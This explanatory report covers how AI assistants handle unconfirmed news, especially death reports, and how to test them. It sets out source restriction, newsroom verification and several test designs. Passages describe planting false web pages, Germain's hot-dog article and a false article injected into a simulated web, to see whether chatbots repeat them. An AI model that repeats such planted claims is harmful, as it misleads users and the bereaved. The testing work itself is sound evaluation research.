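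However, each summary included PolitiFact's rating, so a model only had to find the right summary and copy the rating. The experiment therefore shows how well models do after a trusted source has settled the question. For about 3% of claims, the model didn't receive the matching summary. The right response was then usually "not enough information", but the models often gave a rating anyway. Those few cases are the closest the study comes to a data void, and they suggest that an assistant limited to good sources may still guess when those sources don't cover the question. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* also cautions that models could do worse on breaking news.

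### What happened when chatbots stopped citing Pravda

*AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a May 2025 audit of ten chatbots by NewsGuard, where Sadeghi is an editor. Some chatbots no longer cited the Pravda network's websites, but they still repeated false Russian claims and now cited other propaganda sites for them. The network republishes stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, so the same stories are available elsewhere. It also keeps adding new domains, which a block-list won't contain at first.

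This result fits the explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* well. If chatbots cite Pravda because nothing better exists, blocking it leaves the void for the next propaganda site to fill. The study proposes that search engines work with news organisations to fill voids in advance. This could help with long-running propaganda themes, but not with unexpected events such as a car crash.

The audit is weak evidence that blocking fails. Sadeghi doesn't report how many chatbots changed their citations, how often they repeated the stories, or whether their developers had deliberately blocked Pravda. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) even suggests some improvement, with a failure rate of 24% compared with 33% in March, even though the newer figure also counts failures to respond. But the prompts may have differed, and NewsGuard sends the full version,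 which names the chatbots, only to people at AI companies.

NewsGuard's commercial interest in source ratings matters here too. Sadeghi's article promotes FAILSafe, a NewsGuard product that gives AI developers data on false claims and helps them track the sites that spread them. The product looks more necessary if developers can't solve the problem by blocking one network. That finding is still plausible, because stories are easy to copy to new sites. But it counts against block-lists much more than allow-lists, since an allow-list would exclude the other propaganda sites too.

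### What an allow-list leaves out

An allow-list of trusted sources is likely to miss the local newspaper or funeral home that reports a death first. The problem is worse in languages that the people compiling the list don't read. Suzgun and colleagues found that assistants did worst in Hindi, partly because they relied on English pages. An allow-list of mostly English outlets would make that weakness harder to fix.

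But an unrestricted search is also riskier in languages with little reliable material. Sadeghi cites tests in which chatbots were especially likely to cite Pravda in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. Removing the propaganda could leave users of those languages with very little material, so people who know the local press should choose the sources for each language.

Eyewitnesses are sometimes right long before any institution confirms what they said. The neighbour who named Wrenfield on Friday evening was correct, but the funeral home didn't confirm it until Tuesday. Schuster and colleagues argue that no ranking of sources suits every context, and that individuals can be more credible than institutions. For example, a police force may be a poor source on a death in its own cells. An assistant can report what a witness says without stating it as fact, but a strict allow-list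 would prevent it from seeing the witness's post.

Many trusted outlets also use a website file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers not to visit. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had risen from 23% in September 2023. Some of these crawlers only collect training data, but *Eight in ten of world’s biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 71% of nearly 100 leading British and American news sites blocked crawlers used for live searches. The BBC, the Associated Press and The New York Times blocked every AI crawler in the analysis, while Fox News, GB News and The Independent blocked none.

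An assistant might be unable to read many of the sites on its allow-list. But misinformation sites are easier for assistants to read than trusted ones, which is a reason to restrict sources somewhat.

Contracts and blocked crawlers already influence which outlets assistants use. *Revealed* (2026), by the British think tank IPPR, tested four AI tools with 100 news queries. ChatGPT cited The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement covering such use, in 58% of answers, and never cited the BBC. Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC for 52.5% of the queries they answered. Tobitt's *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's news citations went to a single outlet. An assistant that relies this heavily on one outlet is less likely to notice that outlet's mistakes.

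Trusted sources are sometimes wrong, as when vandals changed Sam Altman's Wikipedia page. News outlets also copy each other, so an assistant that uses only trusted sources still has to check whether those outlets got their information independently.

### Who decides which sources to trust?

Disputes about source ratings have reached American courts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the conservative Media Research Center has argued in published studies that NewsGuard tends to give liberal outlets higher ratings. NewsGuard replies that its criteria are apolitical.

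In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, demanded extensive records from NewsGuard. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the FTC also approved a merger of two advertising groups on terms that effectively barred the merged company from using NewsGuard. NewsGuard sued in February 2026. In April, after three other advertising groups had accepted similar terms, the FTC dropped its demand for records. A judge then refused to block the FTC's actions while the case continued. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that appeal judges have questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm the company suffered.

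An AI developer that built its allow-list from NewsGuard's ratings could face the same accusations of bias. A list of accurate sources may still lean politically. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, the sources that OpenAI's search models cited were overwhelmingly credible by NewsGuard's ratings but leaned left overall. The researchers couldn't tell whether the lean came from the models, their search tools or the range of sources available.

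A developer can avoid much of this dispute by choosing sources according to the fact in question. The police and the funeral home are good sources on whether a man died in a car crash, whatever anyone thinks of national newspapers. This approach helps less with wars and political violence, where the officials who know most may have reasons to mislead.

### When to lift the restriction

A developer could restrict sources only while a story is new, then let the assistant read more widely. A fixed period would be easy to program, but 24 hours is too long for a film star's death and too short for Wrenfield's. Lifting the restriction after a set number of reports works better, as long as copies don't count. Otherwise, spammers could end the restriction by publishing more pages. In the earlier example, confidence was 86% after two independent reports and 97% after three, so a developer who required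 90% would wait for the third report or for a single authoritative one.

The assistant should lift the restriction separately for each claim. The funeral home's notice confirms that Wrenfield has died but may not give a cause. The assistant could then use a wider range of sources about his teaching career while still accepting a cause of death only from his family or an official.

The spam will still be online when the restriction ends, but by then the assistant has confirmed facts to check it against. If the notice gives Wrenfield's age as 54, the assistant can discard pages that give it as 45. It can also identify shared mistakes much more confidently, which makes Dong and colleagues' test for copying more useful.

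### Comparing answers with and without the restriction

A tester can measure the effect of restricting an assistant to trusted sources by putting the same questions to two otherwise identical versions, one with the restriction and one without. Both versions should answer at the same moment, because the search results may change within the hour. The tester repeats the questions every half hour until well after the first authoritative account appears, and records false claims, unanswered questions and the delay before the first correct answer.

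These invented figures show why the results need to be separated by language and by the prominence of the event. The counts are for 100 questions asked three hours after the first public report.

| Events | Restriction | False claims | Unanswered | Median delay to first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity deaths, in English | Off | 9 | 6 | 20 minutes |
| | On | 3 | 8 | 35 minutes |
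| Local deaths, in Hindi | Off | 34 | 30 | 14 hours |
| | On | 4 | 93 | 5 days |

The restriction removes two-thirds of the false claims about the celebrities but delays answers by 15 minutes. It also removes most of the false claims about the local deaths, but only because the assistant answers almost nothing. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and an unanswered question counts as zero, the restriction makes the results for local deaths slightly worse (−1 compared with 2). If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the restriction makes them far better (−33 compared with −270).

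Some questions will never get a correct answer during the test. The tester should count their delay as longer than the whole test instead of leaving them out, because otherwise an assistant that answered only the three easiest questions would look very fast.

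## What should an assistant say when asked whether someone has died?

A report that someone has died is either true or false, unlike an early election count, which can be partly right. Once a hospital has confirmed a death, that fact won't change, but proof that someone was alive last night doesn't show that they are alive this afternoon.

Wrongly reporting a death and wrongly denying one both hurt identifiable people, such as the person's family. In January 2011, several American news outlets wrongly reported that the congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords had died. The false report reached her husband, according to iMediaEthics' *NPR Apologizes, Corrects Stories Claiming Congresswoman Gabby Giffords Died*. If Tobias Wrenfield's sister asks about his funeral and an assistant replies that he is alive, she has to argue with it about whether her brother is dead.

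Death hoaxes are common, so an assistant can't avoid false denials by believing every report. Jackie Chan was a target in November 2025, according to Smith. On 17 September 2026, Google indicated that Billy Joel had died (Guzmán, *Billy Joel is not dead, publicist confirms following Google death hoax*, 2026). Snopes' *Why Are Online Death Hoaxes so Popular?* (2022) describes a website that let anyone enter a celebrity's name, choose a stock story and get a plausible news page. In separate hoaxes, the actors Jeff Goldblum and Tony Danza both supposedly fell off cliffs. An assistant could check for a reused story by searching for it without the name. But earlier hoaxes about the same person prove little about a new report. For example, false news of Queen Elizabeth II's death spread months before she died.

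### How careful institutions confirm a death

In August 2023, a post on the Instagram account of Lil Tay, a teenage rapper, announced that she had died. The BBC assigned the reporter Daniel Rosney to check. As he explained in the Reuters Institute's *How the BBC fact-checks celebrity deaths (and other prominent news stories)*, he noticed that every other outlet was relying on that one post. He emailed the account's contact address to ask for a phone call, searched a database of celebrities' press contacts, and asked police in Canada and the United States, who knew of no such death. After ten hours he had no confirmation, so the BBC didn't report that she had died. The next day she turned out to be alive. Rosney said BBC guidelines require two sources for a story, and that an Instagram post alone would not be enough for a death.

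According to *When is it OK to use anonymous sources*, from the American news agency the Associated Press (AP), an anonymous source on any subject must have direct knowledge, and AP routinely requires more than one independent source. A 2006 statement of AP's standards tells reporters to ask how the source knows. It allows a single source only in rare cases, when an authoritative figure gives information so detailed that nobody could doubt it. The American public broadcaster PBS generally wants at least two authoritative, independent sources on the record before its programmes include breaking news.

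Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons covers anyone born within the past 115 years until a reliable source confirms their death. The policy governs how carefully editors must write, so it isn't evidence that a person is alive. An assistant that cited it to say someone is living would wrongly deny any real death that was still unconfirmed. The policy can also apply for up to two years after a death, particularly to contentious details of a possible suicide or a gruesome crime that affect living relatives.

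These safeguards sometimes fail. In 2018, someone posing as Greece's culture minister tweeted that the film director Costa-Gavras had died, and AP reported it. The impostor revealed the hoax about 20 minutes after the tweet. Caulfield (2018), in *Safety Culture and the Associated Press*, argues that newsrooms should adopt short, fixed checks instead of expecting reporters to notice every clue. Editors can then ask whether reporters followed them. A developer could audit an assistant the same way. However, Caulfield's first check, the blue tick beside a Twitter name, would no longer work because the site now sells ticks.

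Even a source in a position to know can be mistaken. The publicist and manager of the actress Tanya Roberts confirmed her death in January 2021 and retracted the confirmation a day later, according to TheWrap. An assistant should attribute the news of a recent death to whoever confirmed it, and check again if someone asks later.

### How one error about Gabrielle Giffords spread

On 8 January 2011, a gunman shot Giffords in Tucson, Arizona. NPR reported in its 2:01 pm newscast (Eastern time) that she was dead. *Editor's Note* (Meyer, 2011), NPR's apology, attributes the information to two government sources, one of them in the county sheriff's department. Meyer told WNYC Studios' *The Rush to Report* that the other was in the office of a member of Congress.

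NPR therefore had the two sources newsrooms usually want, but neither was treating her. Alicia Shepard, NPR's ombudsman, told the journalism institute Poynter (2012) that NPR had failed to ask either source, "How do you know that?"

A friend of Giffords, who was sitting outside the operating room with her mother, soon phoned the NPR correspondent Ted Robbins to say that Giffords was in surgery. Robbins passed this on, but NPR kept to its story because it had two sources, according to MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011). The friend was far better placed to know than the officials NPR was relying on. Meyer wrote that NPR corrected the error within minutes.

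By then other outlets were repeating the report. According to an AP story published by the Philadelphia television station 6abc, a Fox News anchor cited NPR and one of his own sources at 2:18 pm. CNN also used NPR's report, then quickly added that it had confirmed the death itself. Reuters, CBS and the Huffington Post reported it too, and it appeared briefly on The New York Times' website. Fox and CNN each claimed some confirmation beyond NPR's report, but their sources were also wrong and may have heard the same rumour or NPR's broadcast.

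An assistant that searched at the wrong moment would have found several trusted outlets reporting that Giffords was dead. They would all have passed an allow-list, and they would have satisfied a rule requiring three reports unless the assistant traced each outlet's source. The best clue was that local reporters in Arizona, who had better sources, were still reporting that she was alive. AP also held back from reporting her death. When local and national outlets disagree about whether someone is alive, an assistant should report the disagreement and say that the death is unconfirmed.

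Meyer later concluded that reporting a death requires more than two sources and "absolute authority". For an assistant, the number of sources matters less than how those sources know. It should trace each report to the person behind it and ask whether that person could have treated the patient, seen the body, or heard from someone who did. An assistant can also wait, since it isn't competing to break the story.

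NPR's news blog also carried the false report that Giffords had died, but its writer, Mark Memmott, kept warning readers that nothing was certain. MPR News (2011) asked why anyone would post something so uncertain. That question is fair for a blog but applies less here, because someone who asks an assistant whether Giffords has died has already heard the rumour. Memmott later became NPR's standards editor. In guidance on a death the president had announced, Memmott (2019) told reporters to make clear that NPR had not verified the details itself.

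### When silence is evidence

When a well-known person is reported dead, a lack of coverage by major outlets is evidence against the report, and the evidence grows stronger as time passes. Newsrooms write obituaries of famous people in advance, so they need only confirm the death before publishing. The country singer Loretta Lynn's representative had told AP that she was in poor health, and when she died, AP published a 1,000-word obituary less than a minute after its first alert. The actress Cicely Tyson's representatives wanted a reputable outlet to break the news of her death, and chose AP.

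News outlets generally reserve advance obituaries for well-known public figures, according to Poynter. For everyone else, newspapers increasingly rely on funeral homes and survivors to write the notices, as *A million ways to die online* (Apel, 2015) describes. Major outlets would never report most of these deaths, so the lack of a report is almost no evidence that the person is alive.

Suppose that a report of a death has a 50% chance of being true before the assistant checks the major outlets. If the report is false, assume they will all be silent. If it is true, let *s* be the chance that none of them has reported the death yet. When the assistant finds nothing, the chance that the person is dead becomes:

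*s* / (1 + *s*)

The values of *s* in this table are invented.

| Time since the first report | *s* for a film star | Chance the star is dead | *s* for a music teacher | Chance the teacher is dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 80% | 44% | 100% | 50% |
| Two hours | 10% | 9% | 99% | 50% |
| Two days | 0.1% | 0.1% | 98% | 49% |

If the assistant must be 90% confident, as it must be to name a suspect, it could just barely answer "no" for the star after two hours without reports of a death, but a lack of reports alone would never justify that answer for the teacher.

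Finding no reports of a death suggests that the person is alive only if the assistant's search would have found a report if one existed. Many news sites block AI crawlers, so the assistant should check that its search returns other stories those outlets have published in the past hour. Even if it does, there may be no report yet because a family may keep a celebrity's death private for a while.

Some people fall between the two groups. Enough people searched for Lil Tay to make her reported death a trending topic, but the BBC's database had no press contact for her. It is therefore more useful to classify people by whether newsrooms could confirm their deaths quickly. An assistant could estimate this from how often national outlets have covered the person in the past year. If unsure, it should treat the person as private, which would make its answer less definite but avoid a false denial.

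When a private person dies, the first reliable source may be a relative's post. Wikipedia's *Deceased Wikipedians/Guidelines* covers the deaths of volunteer editors, many of whom are not public figures. It recommends more than one source if possible, and suggests that administrators may check the account of anyone who claims to be a friend or relation. An assistant can't inspect accounts that way, but it can sometimes see whether a relative's account is years old and whether people who knew the person are replying with condolences.

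### Model answers at ten minutes, two hours and two days

The answers below are reasoned proposals, and nobody has tested them on users. In the first invented case, an anonymous account posts that Delphine Arkwright, a famous film actress, has died in a skiing accident, and someone asks an assistant whether the post is true.

| Time since the post | What the assistant finds | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
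| Ten minutes | The post, which gives no source | "I can't confirm that. The only report I found is a ten-minute-old post that gives no source. It's too soon to read much into the lack of news coverage, so ask me again in an hour or two." |
| Two hours | Six websites that repeat the post, and nothing from major outlets | "This is probably false. Every report I found repeats one unsourced post. Major news outlets would normally have reported her death by now, and none has. I haven't found a statement from her family or publicist." |
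| Two days | A newspaper's review of a play she appeared in last night | "No. She was on stage in Leeds last night, according to the Northern Courier. The story about a skiing accident came from an unsourced post on Monday." |

After two hours, the assistant calls the report "probably false" rather than a hoax, because it doesn't know why someone posted it. The final "no" relies on the review, which is much better evidence than silence. If Arkwright had died and her family had told AP within the first two hours, the second answer would be "Yes", with the family's statement as the source.

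Wrenfield's case is harder. A neighbour names him in a Facebook group at 6:05 pm on Friday, and a former pupil asks whether he has died.

| Time since the post | What the assistant finds | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes (Friday, 6:15 pm) | A school staff list and an old concert programme | "I don't know. I found no report about him, but news about a private person can take days to appear online, so that doesn't mean he's safe. Someone close to him may know more." |
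| Two hours (Friday, 8:05 pm) | The local paper's report of a fatal crash, without a name | "I can't confirm that. The local paper reports a fatal crash this afternoon but doesn't name the person who died. I found nothing that connects it to Mr Wrenfield." |
| Two days (Sunday, 6:05 pm) | A police statement that a man of 54 died, and many spam obituaries | "It may be true, but I haven't found confirmation. Police say a 54-year-old man died in Friday's crash and haven't released his name. Several sites have published obituaries of Mr Wrenfield, but they give no source. The school or a local funeral home may announce something soon." |

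The second answer is the most open to objection. If the user is Wrenfield's daughter, a mention of the crash may alarm her before the police reach her. IPSO, the British press regulator, warns journalists in *Deaths and inquests* (2024) not to break news of a death to immediate family, and an assistant seldom knows who is asking. Still, withholding a published report from someone who has asked directly would be evasive, and the crash may be why she is worried. The assistant can give her the police's number if she identifies herself as family. But if a pupil's parent only asks what time Wrenfield's next lesson starts, the assistant shouldn't volunteer a rumour that he is dead.

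The former pupil may also have better evidence than the assistant. If Wrenfield's sister has phoned her with the news, the assistant should accept that she heard it from family and offer condolences without first insisting on a published source. It still shouldn't repeat her account to other users as confirmed.

If his sister had posted the news from her long-established account on Saturday, the assistant could instead have answered, "His sister has posted that he died on Friday." On Tuesday, after the funeral home publishes its notice, the assistant can answer "Yes" and link to the notice.

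### False premises and shared names

The question "When did Delphine Arkwright die?" implies that she is dead. An assistant that searches only for a date may find one on a hoax page, as DuckDuckGo's assistant did with the story about Trump and rabies. The assistant should first search for her name alone to establish whether she has died. If it finds a review of her performance last night, it can reply, "She's alive, as far as I can find. She was on stage last night."

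The assistant should reply differently when the question is about a private person such as Wrenfield. If it finds nothing about his death, it should say, "I haven't found a record of his death, so I can't give you a date."

A date of death in a search engine's information panel isn't enough either. McNeal (2026), in *Google Search corrects results after prematurely declaring OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dead*, reports that Google's panel for Altman had drawn on his vandalised Wikipedia page and showed a date of death that no major outlet had reported. For someone as prominent as Altman, the assistant should treat a date of death with no news coverage as a probable error.

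An assistant can wrongly confirm a death when two people share a name, even if every source is accurate. If a user asks about a music teacher named Tobias Wrenfield, a death notice for an 81-year-old retired farmer of the same name in another county doesn't show that the teacher has died. The assistant should match at least two details besides the name, such as age, town or employer. If it can't, it should describe the person in the notice and ask whether that is who the user means.

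Mistakes like this may also have legal consequences. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) reports that two German courts now treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. A company whose assistant confused the teacher with the farmer might therefore struggle to defend itself by pointing out that the notice was correct.

### Cause of death, funerals and donations

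Someone who can reliably confirm a death may be a poor source on its cause. After the political commentator Lynette Hardaway, known as Diamond, died, her sister falsely implied at a livestreamed memorial that a Covid vaccine had played a role. AP decided not to report the remark until its reporters had the death certificate, which they had already requested. An assistant can usually give the family's account of the cause and attribute it to them ("her family says she had cancer"), but when the cause is medically disputed, it should wait for a death certificate or a statement from a coroner or a doctor who treated the person.

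If nobody has given a cause of death, the assistant should say so and stop. A report that someone died "suddenly" doesn't justify guessing that it was suicide or an overdose. When an authoritative source has confirmed a suicide, the assistant should leave out details of the method, because IPSO warns that excessive detail increases the risk of other people copying it.

The assistant should take a funeral time only from the funeral home, the place of worship or the family, because mourners may travel a long way to attend. It should link to the page and tell the user to check it again before setting out. If the family has asked for a private service, the assistant shouldn't look for the address elsewhere.

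An assistant should be strictest about donation links, giving one only if the funeral home's notice or a relative's established account points to that exact page. Someone who has just lost a friend wants to help quickly and may feel awkward about asking for proof, which gives scammers an obvious opportunity. A scammer could copy a genuine obituary and change only the link, so accurate details elsewhere on the page don't show that the link is genuine. If someone asks on Sunday how to give money to Wrenfield's family, the assistant could answer, "I haven't found an appeal that his family has confirmed. I'd wait for the funeral home's notice, or ask a relative you know."

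## How can these behaviours be tested?

Testers normally compare an assistant's answers with the truth. Before reliable sources exist, nobody can establish the truth, so testers have to judge each answer by what the assistant could have known when it gave it. Suppose that on Friday night an assistant reads three spam obituaries for Tobias Wrenfield and tells his former pupil that Wrenfield has died. Even if that turns out to be true, the assistant was right only by luck, because the same habit of trusting unconfirmed reports would have led it to announce the death of Lil Tay, who was alive.

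A good answer can also turn out to be false. When Tanya Roberts's publicist announced her death in January 2021, an assistant could reasonably have reported it and cited the publicist, although the publicist retracted the statement a day later. A tester who marked both answers against the eventual facts would reward the guess about Wrenfield and penalise the careful report about Roberts, and training an assistant on those marks would teach it to guess.

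### What the assistant could have known

For each question, the tester needs a saved copy of the relevant pages and search results as they stood when the question was asked, to decide whether the evidence supported "yes", "no" or "unconfirmed". The copy should include everything a competent search would have found, not only the pages the assistant read. Otherwise an assistant that never searched could answer "I can't confirm that" about Nicolás Maduro's capture and get full marks.

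The people who make this decision shouldn't know how the story ended, because hindsight makes early clues look stronger than they were. *OpenFC* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, applies a similar time limit to the model. The model has to ignore evidence that appeared after a set time, and the software removes pages that are newer or have no date. Removing undated pages prevents mistakes, but after a private person's death it would also remove scarce evidence. The school staff list that names Wrenfield probably has no date, and on Friday evening it is one of only two genuine pages about him.

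Testers can put questions to an assistant in four ways.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Live questioning during real events | How the product that people use behaves in the first hours | Whether a later version would have done better on the same event |
| Replay, using only pages published before a set time | How several versions of an assistant handle one real event | How the search engine ranked those pages, unless someone saved the rankings |
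| Invented events in a closed, simulated web | Which page or delay causes an error | How often real users meet that error |
| Asking before and after a reliable account appears | Whether the assistant's answer improves once the account is online | Whether the account caused the improvement, unless there is a comparison group |

### Asking during real events

Suzgun and colleagues took useful precautions in their live test on BBC news. They asked all six assistants each day's questions in parallel, so that every assistant searched roughly the same web, and they stated the date in each question. They also used each company's own search system, because users get the search system and the model together.

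But their questions came from published BBC articles, so each test began after the early window had closed. A live test has to begin with the rumour. A tester could watch for sudden rises in searches that combine a name with "died" or "obituary", as Faisal Shah Khan did, and include every report that passes a threshold fixed in advance. Choosing the reports afterwards would favour those that became famous and miss most reports about little-known people, such as music teachers.

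Testers can't repeat a real event. If a developer improves its assistant on Wednesday, they can't find out how the new version would have answered the previous Friday night.

A live test can also change what it measures. Hundreds of automated searches for a dead man's name might look like public interest and attract operators like Khan. It isn't clear whether an assistant's searches count towards public trend data, but testers should run few of them when the person wasn't a public figure. Testers should also use private sessions, because a question posted to Grok on X could lead it to name an innocent person publicly.

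### Replaying past events

Researchers who study AI forecasting have built much of what a replay needs. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replaces the live web with a store of dated English-language news articles from March 2025 to May 2026. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses a similar store and lets the model search more articles each time the simulated date moves forward. A tester could use this method to take one assistant through Wrenfield's case from Friday to Tuesday, then do the same with another.

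Two features of these stores would need to change. Both stores work in whole days, so a question asked at 6:15 pm on Friday could draw on spam that appeared at 9 pm that evening. *Forecast-Dojo* also removes near-duplicates and keeps only the earliest version. That suits forecasting, but much of an assistant's job after a death is recognising when a dozen posts are copies of one Facebook post.

Date filters on ordinary search engines would be easier to use, but they do a poor job of excluding later pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's and DuckDuckGo's filters on about 390 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They set each filter to the day the question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question.

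| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave a major clue | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question, from November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter let through a 2016 article that contained nothing recent, but a "related articles" box on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A list of related headlines could reveal a death just as easily.

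Leaks can make a model look much better than it is. El Lahib and colleagues measured forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Predicting 50% every time gives 0.25. The model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages containing major leaks. The same model identified the leaks and made the forecasts, so it may have made the same misreadings in both tasks, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

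Fewer pages leaked when the cutoff was recent, about 27% for 2025 compared with 46% for 2021. Live blogs would still be a problem in a replay of last week's news, because they keep their original date while reporters add to them for hours. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) deals with this by having a language model ignore the publication date and look for later events in the text.

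Filters still miss some leaks. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter, of which 137 (1.37%) stated later facts. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. If leaks were spread evenly, an assistant that read 20 results per question would see a leak on about 24% of questions. The true share is probably lower, because leaks are likely to cluster around certain questions, and some would be irrelevant to the answer.

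The safest replay uses pages saved at the time, along with their search rankings. The event must also be later than the model's knowledge cutoff, or the model may remember the outcome. Telling it to forget doesn't work reliably. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models can't reliably judge which of their own facts are too recent. A saved event therefore loses its value once developers release models trained on later data, so testers have to keep collecting new events.

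### Inventing events in a closed web

In a simulated web, the tester creates every page, so they know the truth from the start and the public can't come across the falsehoods. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, used a language model to create four simulated webs, with 15,476 articles on 77 invented websites. They asked six OpenAI models 587 questions, ten times each under two conditions: with normal search results, and with a single plausible but false article at the top of the first search.

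GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly with normal results and 18.2% with the false article added. o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 used its search and reading tools an average of 6.6 times per question with the false article and 6.5 times without it, so the conflict between sources hardly made it look further. People using the same search system got 98% right with normal results and 93% with the false article, though the sample was small and came from one world. All six models are now old, and current assistants may do better.

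Because nothing else changed between the two conditions, the false article must have caused the drop. Live questioning can almost never establish a cause so clearly. But true accounts were always available in several other articles, so these worlds didn't contain a data void. To create one, a tester could hold back the true articles and release them on a schedule.

A tester could also write two versions of Wrenfield's story that are identical until Tuesday. In one, the funeral home then posts a notice. In the other, the school announces that he is recovering in hospital. On Friday night the assistant sees the same pages in both, so the same answer must be right in both. An assistant that answers "yes" each time will match one ending, but the tester can see that it was guessing.

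Shah and Ozgur acknowledge that invented articles tend to resemble each other more than real ones do. They withheld most of their articles because others could use the same method to mass-produce false stories. This is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from checking the whole test. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which imitates the styles of more and less trustworthy sources, produces new documents for each test, so a model is less likely to have seen the answers in training.

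### Asking before and after a fact check

A fact-checking organisation can time tests around the publication of a reliable account, because it publishes the account itself. In a trial that Full Fact published in August 2026, its reporters asked Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok neutral questions before and after each fact check appeared.

Full Fact's list of 39 major errors has 33 entries from before publication and six from afterwards. One entry can cover several models that made the same mistake. In five of the six later entries, at least one model repeated an earlier error. For example, two Gemini models still accepted a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, and Grok still accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. In the sixth, Grok made a new error, claiming that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

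Some corrected answers cited Full Fact's own articles, which is good evidence that the fact checks helped, but how much they helped is harder to tell. Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors. Other organisations may also have debunked the same claims in the meantime, and the companies may have changed their models. A comparison group would help account for both possibilities. Full Fact could create one by asking the assistants twice about claims it had considered but decided not to cover, since delaying a fact check of a harmful claim would be unethical.

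OpenAI also objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. A model that can't open a link has to guess what the post shows. Stating that guess as fact is still a failure, but a different one from mistaking a fake for real footage. Many of the claims were also about old footage that someone could have traced before Full Fact published, so the first round of questions didn't always fall in a data void.

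The same design would work for questions about deaths. A tester could ask about Wrenfield just before the funeral home's notice appears, an hour after and a day after. This would measure how long the assistant takes to find the notice. That delay matters most to people planning to attend the funeral.

### Planting a false page on the open web

In the experiment that Schneier described, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested assistants in early 2026 by publishing a false article on his own website. The article ranked "the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs", with Germain first, and cited an invented championship in South Dakota. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), it took 20 minutes to write. Within a day, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

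Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's data showed essentially no searches for the subject. Germain had made his claim in a data void, so his page had no competition. His result shows that one page can be enough, but not how often such pages succeed. Guerra and colleagues' 56 invented claims are better evidence of how often they do.

Germain explained his choices in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He named only invented reporters and real ones who had agreed. He decided against calling himself the best technology reporter because he thought that might be unethical, and looked for something sillier. Google and OpenAI told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

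Publicity soon interfered with attempts to repeat the experiment. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published an article that ranked her first, but the AI answer still named Germain. He suspects that several blog posts and the BBC's report on his hoax had strengthened his claim, even though the BBC's report said it was untrue. A tester should therefore record all the results before publishing anything about them.

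The main advantage of planting a page is that it tests the real search engine and the real product with a claim the tester knows to be false, which a closed web can't do. The main drawback is that it can deceive people who haven't agreed to take part in the test. Germain also wrote a page about traffic police who excelled at hula-hooping. When Scientific American's presenter, who knew the page was false, searched for the subject during the interview, Google's AI Overview listed his invented officers. Other people who searched for it might not have known they were invented.

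Planting a page with a false claim seems acceptable if the claim is trivial, names no real person without consent, and couldn't influence a decision about health, money or safety. A notice at the top saying the claim is false would protect human readers, but it would also alert the assistant and ruin the test. Afterwards, the tester should replace the page with a correction instead of deleting it, because other sites may have copied the claim.

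By these standards, nobody should plant a false report of a death. Relatives could see the report even if the supposed victim had agreed to it, and an invented name might belong to a real person. Tests of how assistants handle false death reports should use a closed web or rumours already circulating.

### Why a test needs true events as well as hoaxes

NewsGuard (2025) describes its monthly audit as a benchmark for how AI tools handle "provably false claims". The audit is a sensible way to measure how often chatbots spread hoaxes, but an assistant that denied every claim would get a perfect score.

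Suppose a tester collects 100 reports of deaths, 50 real and 50 false. After an hour, no authoritative source has commented on any of them. After a day, authoritative sources have confirmed 40 of the real deaths and refuted 30 of the false reports, which leaves 30 unsettled. An assistant gets one point for the answer that the evidence supports at that time, and loses one for an unsupported "yes" or "no". Answering "unconfirmed" after a report has been settled scores zero, because it is unhelpful but makes no unsupported claim about whether the person died.

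| Policy | False reports rejected, out of 50 | Points for all 100 reports after an hour | Points for all 100 reports after a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every report | 0 | −100 | −20 |
| Deny every report | 50 | −100 | −40 |
| Call every report unconfirmed | 0 | 100 | 30 |

An assistant that denies every report looks perfect in the first column, the only column that a test made up of hoaxes would measure. When the test also includes true reports, this assistant scores worst after a day because it denies 40 confirmed deaths.

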